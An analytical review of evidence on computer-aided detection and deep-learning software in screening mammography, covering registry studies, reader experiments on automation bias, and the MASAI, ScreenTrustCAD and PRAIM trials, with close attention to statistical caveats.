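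The DCIS detection rate is the only measure in the table with a statistically significant difference, but the evidence that CAD raised it is not strong. Without adjustment, the rates were 1.33 per 1,000 with CAD and 1.16 without, a gap that could be due to chance. However, earlier studies also tended to find more DCIS with CAD, and CAD was good at marking the calcifications typical of DCIS. Sensitivity is a poor measure of such a gain because DCIS seldom causes symptoms, so a case that a radiologist overlooks will rarely be found within a year and counted as missed.

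The two groups also differed in how recently the women had been screened. Of the women screened with CAD, 73% had attended screening about a year earlier, against 57.5% of those screened without it. Longer gaps leave more cancers to find at each visit, which would raise the detection rate in the group without CAD. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, race, calendar year and registry. They did not include breast density in the main adjustment, and the records lacked it for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD. When they compared women of similar density, they again found no gain in cancers detected with CAD.

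### The radiologists who read both ways

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing those who use CAD with those who don't can mislead. Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The adjusted odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD versus without it was 0.53, with an uncertainty range of 0.29 to 0.97.

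Taken at face value, the result means that the same radiologists were worse at finding cancer when they used CAD. In Group Health Research Institute's press release, Lehman called the result "even more troubling" and suggested that radiologists might depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious lesions it had not marked. The journal article, however, describes the result as a subgroup finding that readers should interpret with caution.

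That caution is justified because the whole finding depends on roughly 15 cancers. The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations, so half of them read 7% or less of their examinations without it. Together they read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without. At the study's average cancer rate, the unaided readings would have included about 225 cancers, or two per radiologist, of which the radiologists missed about 23. At the miss rate they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, or roughly 15 more.

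The examinations read without CAD may also have differed from those read with it. Lehman and colleagues describe these radiologists as working at some sites that had the software and others that did not, so the analysis may compare clinics as much as ways of reading. If the clinic without CAD had more women with large, obvious tumours, the same radiologist would miss fewer cancers there. Lehman and colleagues also raise the possibility that radiologists who could choose used CAD for the more difficult mammograms. If a clinic installed CAD partway through the study, its unaided readings would all be from the earlier years, and the adjustment for this subgroup did not include the year.

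The result raises the concern that CAD may cause radiologists to miss cancers, but does not prove it. A clinic could test this properly by withholding the CAD marks from a random 7% of examinations, so that the two groups of mammograms would differ only in whether the radiologist saw the marks.

### False alarms on film and digital images

The studies disagree about false alarms but agree that CAD brought no gain in the number of invasive cancers found.

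| Study | Images | False alarms and follow-up tests with CAD | Invasive cancers with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | Film | Recall rate up from 10.1% to 13.2% | No significant change in number found |
| Fenton, 2011 | Film | False-positive rate up from 8% to 9% | No gain in sensitivity |
| Fenton, 2013 | Mostly film | 28% higher odds of a diagnostic mammogram | No difference in number diagnosed |
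| Lehman, 2015 | Digital | No increase in recalls (8.7% with, 9.1% without) | 2.9 per 1,000 with, 3.0 without |

Not all four studies show that CAD raises false alarms, and they do not clearly show that digital images removed the problem. In Lehman and colleagues' raw counts, radiologists recalled 10.3% of women with CAD and 9.0% without it. The published rates, 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without, come from a statistical model and describe a typical radiologist. The two sets of figures can differ if some radiologists with high recall rates also read many mammograms with CAD.

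The model is the fairer comparison because it is meant to separate the effect of the software from the habits of the people who used it. Results from the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD support it. Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without, and after adjustment there was no significant difference. Still, the conclusion that CAD did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, whereas cancer detection was equal even in the raw data, at 4.3 per 1,000 in both groups.

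Several differences could explain why the increase disappeared. Digital images did not need scanning, and manufacturers had reduced the number of false marks. Nishikawa told Yeager in 2012 that an average four-image mammogram had two false marks, compared with 3.7 for MammoReader a decade earlier. Radiologists may also have become used to dismissing the marks. The study designs differed too. Fenton's 2007 figures compare the same clinics before and after they installed CAD, while Lehman's mostly compare different radiologists, many of whom always or never used it. None of these studies can show how much each difference contributed.

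### How the researchers answered CAD's defenders

Most of the objections dated from 2007, when CAD specialists complained that only seven of the 43 facilities in Fenton's study used CAD, that radiologists read only 7% of the mammograms with it, and that different radiologists read the mammograms with and without CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. Fenton and colleagues' 2011 study included 25 facilities that had adopted CAD. In Lehman and colleagues' study, radiologists read 79% of the mammograms with CAD, and an analysis of 107 radiologists compared each one's readings with and without it.

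All of this evidence was observational. Lehman and colleagues could control for radiologists' experience only by comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without computer-aided detection, and they could not compare two readings of the same mammogram. More data made chance a less likely explanation for the results but could not correct for differences between clinics that the registries did not record.

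Lehman and colleagues also tested the defenders' argument that radiologists needed more time to learn the software. They excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no difference on any measure. This answers the objection for ordinary practice, but it does not show what radiologists could achieve with proper training, which Lehman and colleagues accepted might improve the results.

The complaint about old software was harder to answer. Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2007 that CAD users thought the version in Fenton's study was out of date, and the American College of Radiology suggested that newer versions might perform better. Lehman's study covered later systems used on digital images, but its most recent mammograms were almost six years old when it appeared. Researchers have to wait for cancers to appear, then link and analyse the records, so a manufacturer can nearly always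 say that its current version is better than the one studied. That may be true, but clinics were paying for the new versions before anyone had tested the claim in practice. Donald Berry, a statistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, wrote in an editorial on the 2011 study that companies should improve the software in experiments, "not while exposing millions of women" to a technology that might do more harm than good.

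Daniel Kopans of Harvard Medical School had objected that the 2007 study did not examine whether CAD helped find cancers at an earlier stage. Fenton's next two studies did, but their results conflicted. The 2011 study found no shift in stage, while the 2013 study found a small shift towards earlier stages among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues did not compare stage or tumour size. The registry studies therefore addressed earlier diagnosis less well than the defenders' other arguments. Nishikawa still believed that radiologists read screening mammograms better with CAD than without it.

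Commercial ties do not explain the unfavourable results. A co-author of the 2011 study held stock options in the CAD manufacturer Hologic, and Lehman had received grants from GE Healthcare.

### Fenton's call to end the benefit

By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 for each use of CAD, while many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues, like Elmore and Lee, put the national cost at over $400 million a year. Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, called that a gross underestimate because it was based on Medicare's rate. But the study's figures imply roughly 26 million examinations a year, which would cost only about $180 million at $7 each.

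Clinics had kept using the software after the earlier findings, although the researchers who surveyed digital facilities had thought the consortium's studies might reduce its use, according to Radiology Business.

In a commentary accompanying Lehman's study, Fenton conceded that digital mammography might itself improve radiologists' reading so much that any benefit from CAD would be undetectable (Imaging Technology News, 2015). That was a reason to doubt that the software was worthless. But studies of well over a million mammograms had failed to establish a benefit, which was enough reason to stop paying extra for CAD, even without proof that it harmed women.

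AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* quotes Fenton's commentary: "Congress should therefore rescind the Medicare benefit for CAD use." He also wanted society to invest broadly in later technologies only after large evaluations had proved that they worked in ordinary practice and justified their cost.

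## Why readers gained so little from the marks

CAD marked most cancers, including many that radiologists had overlooked, yet radiologists in ordinary practice found few additional cancers with it, if any. One reason is that very few marks pointed to a cancer the radiologist had missed. In experiments, readers often dismissed even those marks. Other experiments suggest that readers relied on the software when it marked nothing, and so missed cancers they would have found alone.

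### One useful mark in 5,000

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, five have cancer, and the radiologist finds four of the cancers unaided. MammoReader made 1,099 marks on 300 routine examinations, so it would make about 3,660 marks on these women's examinations. According to its approval summary, transcribed by Innolitics, it marked 69% of the missed cancers that experts would have followed up if something had drawn their attention to them. If the fifth cancer has the same chance of being marked, about one mark in 5,300 would point to a cancer the radiologist would have missed.

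| Assumptions | Total marks for each useful one |
|---|---|
| 3.7 marks per woman, 69% chance of marking the missed cancer | about 5,300 |
| The same, with 1.5 marks on each marked cancer | about 3,500 |
| 3.7 marks per woman, 23% chance | about 16,000 |
| 2 marks per woman, 77% chance (closer to ImageChecker) | about 2,600 |

The 69% favors the software because it excludes missed cancers that experts could not see, or would not have acted on, even in hindsight. Including them lowers the chance to 23%. On the other hand, many cancers appear in two views, and MammoReader made an average of 1.5 correct marks per cancer case. Fenton's team estimated in 2007 that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each cancer marked, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study questions accuracy breast CAD*. This estimate is close to the last row of the table if it counts only cancers that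 the radiologist had missed.

The ten radiologists in MammoReader's recall experiment read an average of 2,818 mammograms a year. Under the first set of assumptions, a radiologist with that workload would see more than 10,000 marks a year, and about two of them would point to a missed cancer.

### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark, or they would recall most of the women they screen. In Freer and Ulissey's study, they rejected 97.4% of marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. In the MammoReader experiment, about 5,500 marks led to 45 extra recalls, or about one for every 120 marks. Radiologists who dismiss so many marks risk dismissing correct ones too.

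The best measurement of this comes from a British experiment reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005). Fifty film readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with ImageChecker and once without. The marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) then analysed the individual decisions on the cancers. The last row and column below are calculated from that paper's counts.

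| Decisions on cancers | Software marked the cancer | Software missed the cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without CAD | 314 | 427 | 741 |
| Wrong without CAD, right with it | 147 | 73 | 220 |
| Right without CAD, wrong with it | 113 | 89 | 202 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 34 | −16 | 18 |

If readers had acted on every correct mark and changed nothing else, they would have corrected 314 errors in 2,994 decisions, and sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. The actual net gain was 18 decisions, or 0.6 points. Readers kept their original decision on more than half of the missed cancers that were correctly marked. The 113 new errors on correctly marked cancers probably have little to do with the software, since people who judge a doubtful image twice often change their minds. But the same inconsistency must also account for some of the 147 improvements, so the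 marks caused fewer than 147.

The large number of false marks cannot fully explain these dismissals. A third of the women in Taylor's test had cancer, so at MammoReader's marking rates about one mark in 7 would be correct, compared with one in 430 in ordinary screening. Readers still dismissed most of the correct marks on missed cancers, presumably because many of these cancers looked harmless even when marked.

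Other studies found fewer dismissals, but they included cancers that readers had already noticed before seeing the marks. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers used CAD on 10,096 old screening mammograms, including 315 from women whose cancer was found then or later. The software correctly marked 119 of the cancers, and the readers dismissed 22 of those (18%). In the CADET II trial, readers ignored 16 correctly marked cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*. Lesion size and the number of marks did not affect whether readers ignored a correct mark, but they ignored 12 of 31 subtle lesions, which were the ones they most needed help with.

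The software also tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) divided the 60 cancers in Taylor's experiment by how many readers had missed them without CAD. ImageChecker marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest. A less accurate program might have helped readers more if its mistakes had differed from theirs.

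### Cancers that the software left unmarked

According to Povyakalo and colleagues, ImageChecker's labelling stated that radiologists who used the device as instructed would be no more likely to miss a cancer than in routine screening. Another British experiment casts doubt on this. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and chose the cancers so that ImageChecker had missed 20 of the 30. Twenty readers who had taken part in Taylor's experiment judged the mammograms with CAD, and their sensitivity was only 52%. To see whether the cancers were simply hard to find, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same mammograms without CAD, and those readers reached 68%.

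| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers on images with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers on images with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women | 90% about | 86% about |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Of the other cancers on unmarked images, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without it, which is still a large gap.

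The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including those with correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain part of the gap, but the gap was much wider for cancers on unmarked images (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points). A lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain their results, because 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

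In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues reported a possible explanation from observations of British readers at work. Readers sometimes noticed something doubtful but took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall the woman. They also used marks as advice on what a finding meant, although they had been told to use them only to direct attention. One reader said of a difficult image that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Readers may also search an unmarked image less carefully, but the researchers found no evidence of this in their own studies.

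Readers have some reason to rely on the absence of marks, because an image without marks is less likely to show cancer. In Gilbert and colleagues' set of old mammograms, the software made no marks on 36% of the healthy women's images, but it failed to mark only 5 of the 85 cancers found at that screening round. In Taylor's experiment, the recall rate for healthy women whose images had no marks was about six percentage points lower when readers used CAD. Relying on the absence of marks can therefore spare healthy women a recall, but it can also lead a reader to pass over a cancer the software has missed.

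Gilbert and colleagues concluded that missing marks had not misled their readers, who recalled 29 women whose cancer the software had not marked. This shows that readers sometimes overrule the software, but not how many more women they would have recalled without it. Their counts also follow a pattern like the one in the 2004 experiment. Among women whose cancer the software had missed, readers recalled 21 of 85 (25%) when it had marked something else and 8 of 108 (7%) when it had marked nothing. Images without marks may have had less to see, so this comparison also cannot establish whether missing marks misled readers.

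Readers therefore plausibly relied on the absence of marks, and some experimental evidence supports this, but nobody has measured how many cancers were missed in clinics as a result. Such reliance would fit Lehman and colleagues' finding that radiologists who read both with and without CAD were less sensitive with it, though that finding rests on about 15 cancers.

### Stronger and weaker readers

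William Poller, a breast specialist in Pittsburgh, told Diagnostic Imaging that CAD had already proved more helpful to less experienced readers. Povyakalo and colleagues tested a similar idea by ranking the 50 readers in Taylor's experiment by their sensitivity plus specificity without CAD. For the 44 lower-ranked readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the top six, it lowered sensitivity on the hardest cancers by 14.5 points (uncertainty range 3.4 to 25.7).

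The second result would be alarming if it held in practice, but it comes from only 89 decisions, of which about 13 fewer were correct with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues chose where to divide the readers and cancers after looking at the data, which makes a large difference easier to find by chance. They also picked the top six readers for doing well without CAD, and people selected for one good performance tend to do less well the next time. They thought this had little influence, because a reader's overall rank was only weakly related to sensitivity. But the six had found 40% of the hardest cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for the other readers, so some of the fall was to be expected.

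Taylor's team had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. In a later test with 100 digital mammograms, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* found that sensitivity rose by similar amounts for seven breast radiologists (3.2 points) and 13 trainees (2.6 points). There is little evidence for the hypothesis that CAD helped weak readers and harmed strong ones.

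### Looking at the marks first

Radiologists may also have gained little because they looked at the CAD marks before reading the image themselves. A reader who starts with the marks may search the rest of the image less thoroughly. Carl D'Orsi had heard of radiologists who worked this way, but the registry studies did not separate them from those who followed the label and read the image first. How often this happened, and whether it led radiologists to miss cancers, is unknown.

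Radiologists probably did not always follow the label in everyday practice, since readers in the British observations used the marks as diagnostic advice even while researchers were watching. A radiologist working alone, with a long list of mammograms to read, has more reason to take shortcuts.

With some newer products, readers are meant to look at the marks first. Innolitics lists MammoScreen, which uses deep learning, as a concurrent reading aid that marks the image and scores how suspicious each finding is.

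### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Since 2023, researchers have tested automation bias more directly by giving readers deliberately wrong advice. The best-known experiment in mammography is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

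| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures overstate the likely harm in a clinic, because a product that gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose its users' trust, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer. The table compares ratings made with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without advice. A suggested rating also gives a reader more to follow than a CAD mark, which only shows a location.

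In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them unaided, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With so few readers, it is uncertain whether experience protects against false marks. Resisting a false mark is also a different task from spotting something the software has missed.

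In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they changed their ratings after seeing AI output. Some said they had overlooked a finding, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An aid can thus make readers surer of an opinion without giving them a new reason for it, though people's accounts of their own decisions are not always reliable.

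Automation bias is also hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts an answer as automation bias if a trainee's rating or treatment plan matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This would include trainees who would have made the same mistake alone, so such a measure needs a comparison with answers given without the AI.

Designers have hoped that confidence scores would help readers tell correct marks from false ones. ImageChecker had an early version of such scores in 2008, drawing larger marks where it found stronger evidence of cancer. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, readers recalled 49 of 52 women whose cancerous mass had a large mark and 17 of 24 whose mass had a small one. For calcifications, mark size made no clear difference. The software probably gave large marks to the more obvious masses, which readers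 would have recalled anyway, so the study cannot show that size influenced them. If it did, it also had a drawback, because readers recalled more healthy women when the marks were large.

The case for explanations is even weaker. The British observers noticed that readers wanted to know why the software had marked a spot and made up their own explanations when the reason was unclear. Alberdi and colleagues suggested offering explanations on request but warned that unreliable ones could cause further problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. Warnings may not stop people from accepting wrong answers. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect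 AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

These experiments show that wrong advice can sway trained readers, but not how often it does so in screening. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) calls direct evidence from breast-imaging workflows limited and many of the effects it discusses theoretical.

### From the test set to the clinic

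A real gain in a test set can bring too many false recalls to be worthwhile in a clinic, where cancer is much rarer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 taken before an interval cancer appeared. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their recall rate among the other women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. That is about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer recalled. With five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would produce about 140 false recalls per extra cancer, close to the 156 that Fenton's team estimated for American clinics in 2007.

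Under the equal-bell-curve model, these radiologists had an AUC of about 0.64 with and without CAD, so they may just have recalled women more readily when using it. The test and Fenton's study therefore agree better than their headline results suggest.

Readers may also behave differently when they know they are in a test. Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier research in which mammographers' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy in practice. Readers in clinics can consult medical records, and in Britain they often discuss doubtful cases with a colleague, whereas participants in Taylor's experiment decided alone. Over months of use, readers also learn what the software tends to mark, and how well they read without it may change. Taylor and colleagues accepted that the marks might have effects in routine use that an experiment could not detect, and those effects could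 be good or bad.

Newer aids may raise the same problem even without adding marks. Software that sorts mammograms by risk gives radiologists some lists with many more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) suggests that this could unconsciously change how readily they recall women.

Manufacturers now commonly test readers together with the software, an improvement on the approval studies that estimated what a radiologist would do with a mark. In one clearance summary transcribed by Innolitics, 23 radiologists read 240 examinations, and an aid raised their average AUC from 0.797 to 0.871. The software alone scored 0.883, so adding a radiologist did not improve on it in that test. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand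 also question the assumption that people and AI will catch each other's errors, warning that users may reject good advice as well as follow bad advice.

Tests should therefore compare readers using the software, in the place where they will use it, with the same kind of reader working without it. In Taylor's experiment, readers gained only 0.6 points of a possible 10.5, which nobody could have predicted from the software's accuracy alone. An experiment with 60 cancers among 180 women also cannot show what happens when a reader sees one cancer in 200. Alberdi and colleagues suggested adding occasional fictitious cases with wrong output to readers' normal workload to keep them alert to the software's failures. A clinic could also use these cases to measure how often the software's errors mislead its readers, provided that some readers judged the same images unaided.

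## Deep-learning aids for mammograms and their randomised trials, 2019 to 2026

The MASAI trial, which began in southwest Sweden in April 2021, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women attending routine screening to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers than under standard double reading and did 44% fewer readings, and interval cancers stayed within the trial's preset limit. No large study of older computer-aided detection (CAD) systems in everyday screening had found similar results. But in MASAI's comparison group, two Swedish radiologists read each mammogram. American clinics usually use one, and they have adopted such software without a comparable trial of their own.

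### From marks to a score for the whole examination

The older systems relied heavily on rules engineers wrote, such as keeping groups of small bright spots with a certain spacing. A deep-learning system learns what to look for from labelled mammograms, using a network that passes each image through many layers of calculation. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe how the German company Vara built one. Its developers used more than two million images labelled from radiology reports and biopsies, and radiologists outlined findings on more than 200,000 of them. The software combines the scores of each woman's current images, and any earlier ones the clinic has, into a single number between 0 and 1.

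A clinic can use such a score in ways that marks don't allow. It can send low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two. It can also treat a score above some cut-off as a recommendation for recall, which makes the software an independent reader. Vara's product has two cut-offs. One network, tuned to miss very few cancers, tags about 60% of examinations as normal, and another, tuned to raise few false alarms, flags the most suspicious 1.5%. By comparison, the earlier MammoReader put an average of 3.7 marks on each woman's mammograms.

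### Early claims from stored mammograms

Researchers first tested these systems on archived mammograms, much as the makers of CAD had done. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used screening mammograms taken from 429 Swedish women before their interval cancers appeared. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then judged whether the cancer was visible in hindsight and whether the software had located it correctly.

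The ImageChecker study had a similar design but left out interval cancers. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary of such studies, AI detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that radiologists missed but can see or suspect in hindsight. Like ImageChecker's 77%, this range is for the software alone.

Reader studies were also encouraging. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one in which a system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. It also cites a review of 16 studies in which software alone had a higher AUC than the radiologists in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81). For consecutive women from real screening programmes, however, the software did only about as well as the original readings. The advantage in reader studies may therefore partly reflect how radiologists perform under test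 conditions.

In 2021 Freeman, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues at the University of Warwick reviewed the evidence on AI for the British screening programme and found it too weak to support adoption. No study had measured the accuracy of AI in live screening. In the three large retrospective studies, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

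### How radiologists used the software in MASAI

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The software was Transpara 1.7, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

1. After a woman's mammogram, the clinic's image archive randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading.
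2. In the AI group, Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
3. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
4. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
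5. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the marks comes from the old CAD labels. Showing them the score first is new. The researchers did it to introduce what they call a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and overlook fewer cancers when they knew it was high. Experimenters usually treat such bias as a hazard. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much the score, the marks and the sorting each contributed.

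The 16 radiologists were experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people read for both groups. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the trial, whereas the manufacturers had run the studies that supported CAD's approval.

### Cancers found in MASAI

The interval cancer figures in this table are calculated from the rates that Gommers and colleagues published in 2026. The other figures come from Hernström and colleagues.

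| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive | 270 | 217 |
| Of these, in situ (mostly DCIS) | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. The uncertainty range for the relative increase is 9% to 51%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, unlike in the registry studies of CAD. These additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists also found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI than without it (16 against 6).

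Overdiagnosis remains possible. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase the number of low-grade DCIS cases, which are the least likely to cause harm. But grade I cancers, the least aggressive-looking invasive cancers, rose from 67 to 100 and made up 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. The number of cancers at stage 2 or above hardly differed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says the small, node-negative cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That is too confident, because harmless cancers would also be expected to be small and node-negative.

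The gain in cancer detection grew as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software and trusted it more. Learning could explain the rise in the AI group but not the fall in the control group, so chance probably contributed.

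A health service that adopts AI may detect 29% more cancers in the first round of screening. After that, the detection rate should fall back towards its old level, as in Nishikawa's model of CAD, even if the software keeps working.

### Interval cancers and the meaning of "non-inferior"

The researchers designed MASAI as a safety test of whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20% if radiologists did far fewer readings. That limit amounts to about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The data are compatible with a rise of at most 18%, so the researchers could call AI-supported reading non-inferior. This means that it is unlikely to be worse than standard reading by more than the agreed amount, not that the two are equal or that AI-supported reading is better.

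Some accounts went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which follows the journal's press release, states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The MASAI trial found a 12% difference, but a difference that large would often arise by chance. Establishing a true 12% reduction would take about 1,900 interval cancers, which at MASAI's rates would require screening well over a million women.

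Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). They present both differences as descriptive, and chance could explain either.

Between the screening visit and the end of follow-up, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer women in that group had an interval cancer. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Chance may account for part of the gap of 65. The rest must be cancers that remain undiagnosed in the control group, or cancers that would never have caused any trouble.

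The next screening round should help to distinguish these explanations. If AI brought diagnoses forward, radiologists will find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round, especially advanced ones. If the additional cancers were harmless, radiologists will see no such fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of MASAI's three main analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

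The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, because every additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional detections, whether or not they helped the women concerned. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain for women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%, but the same caution applies.

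### False alarms and workload

MASAI's results on false alarms are much better than CAD's. With AI, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, which leaves seven more false alarms. In 2007, Fenton's team estimated 156 false alarms for each additional cancer found with CAD. MASAI's uncertainty range runs from 9% fewer false alarms with AI to 11% more.

The radiologists kept false alarms low by often overruling the software. Transpara gave its highest score to 7.2% of the women in the AI group, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. Even among the roughly 1% whom the software rated as extra-high risk, they recalled only 39%. Hernström and colleagues conclude that a low rate of false alarms depends on radiologists being able to dismiss what the software flags.

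The number of readings fell by 44%, but reading time probably fell by less. Most of the eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which go quickly. Eisemann and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds for mammograms that Vara had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. The MASAI researchers are still working on the economic analysis needed to judge whether the saving justifies the price of the software. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the final report's lead author, as saying that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workloads. The finding of non-inferiority supports that conclusion better than it supports a claim of fewer interval cancers.

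### ScreenTrustCAD and a machine as second reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women by Dembrower and colleagues, tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists who usually read each mammogram. In the study, two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram. The radiologists did not see the AI's results at this stage, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it, and the radiologists at the meeting could see the AI's findings.

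The researchers could then work out what any combination of readers would have achieved. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (uncertainty range 0% to 9%), a gain of only 11 cancers, and recalled 4% fewer women.

ScreenTrustCAD, like CADET II, compared different readings of the same mammograms, which removes differences between groups of women and makes a small gain easier to detect. But two radiologists read every mammogram, and each knew that a colleague would read it too. They might read differently if the only other reader were software. Researchers also cannot attribute interval cancers to one combination of readers or another. A woman whose cancer only the AI had noticed went on to treatment, so nobody can know whether it would otherwise have been diagnosed before her next screen.

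### PRAIM and radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study PRAIM covered far more women, but its researchers did not assign them at random. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use Vara's viewer. If at least one of them did, the examination was placed in the AI group.

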